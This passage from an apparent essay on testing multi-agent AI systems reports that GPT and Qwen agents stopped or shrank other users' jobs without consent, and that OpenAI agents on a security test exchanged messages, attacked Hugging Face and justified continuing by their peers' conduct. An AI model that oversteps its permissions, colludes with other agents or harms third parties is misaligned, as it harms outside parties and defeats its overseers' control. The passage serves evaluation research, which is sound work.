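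Some of the weakest results come from older models. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on only 25% of programming tasks, about half the rate for one agent with the same total workload. Mythos 5's results on truces, lies and group decisions suggest that better models may remove part of the problem.

Good individual behaviour carries over to groups in some respects. Anthropic rated Opus 5 its most aligned model at the time on an automated audit of behaviour. In the teams with a computing budget, Opus 5 was also the only model that never stopped or shrank another user's job without consent, whereas the GPT and Qwen agents did so about four to seven times per run. Yet its teams organised themselves poorly, achieving less than half of what its coordinator did.

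There is also some evidence that agents can influence each other harmfully without a researcher arranging it. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test left each other messages and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Some justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing the same. This was not a controlled comparison, and it doesn't show how often agents influence each other this way. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring and was using models with weakened refusals, and Anderson notes that the agents that found the messages were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

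### Partners outside the sample

One failed run proves that a failure is possible, but successful runs only put an upper limit on the failure rate, and only for partners like those in the test.

Suppose an owner tests a buying agent with ten sellers' agents, 1,000 times each, and nothing goes wrong. The 10,000 runs provide a lot of evidence about those ten sellers, but they are still a sample of only ten sellers, even if the owner picked them at random. If 26% of all sellers could make the agent fail, a random ten would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% could, the owner would need to test about 300 sellers, chosen at random from all those the agent will meet, and see no failures.

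Nobody can draw such a sample of unfamiliar agents, because some do not exist yet and others will change their models or instructions after the test. Dishonest sellers will also seek out agents they can exploit, so a type of seller that is rare in the market may be common among those that approach a particular agent. Larger groups make the task harder still. With 20 models, there are 20 agents to test alone but 8,855 different groups of four, counting groups that use a model more than once, even if every agent has the same instructions.

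Testers can add difficult partners. The reader's *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* suggest replacing the four scouts with 30 to 50 and having a growing share of them tell the same false story. This would reveal more weaknesses, but the test would cover only the deceptions testers had thought of.

A proof does not depend on a sample of test partners. For example, the price limit in the small program that approves shoe purchases holds for any seller, as long as the agent cannot bypass the program. But such a proof doesn't establish that the agent will share a decisive fact, recognise a lie or agree to a sensible truce. Owners can only test for these behaviours, and the results become less reliable the more a new partner differs from those in the sample.
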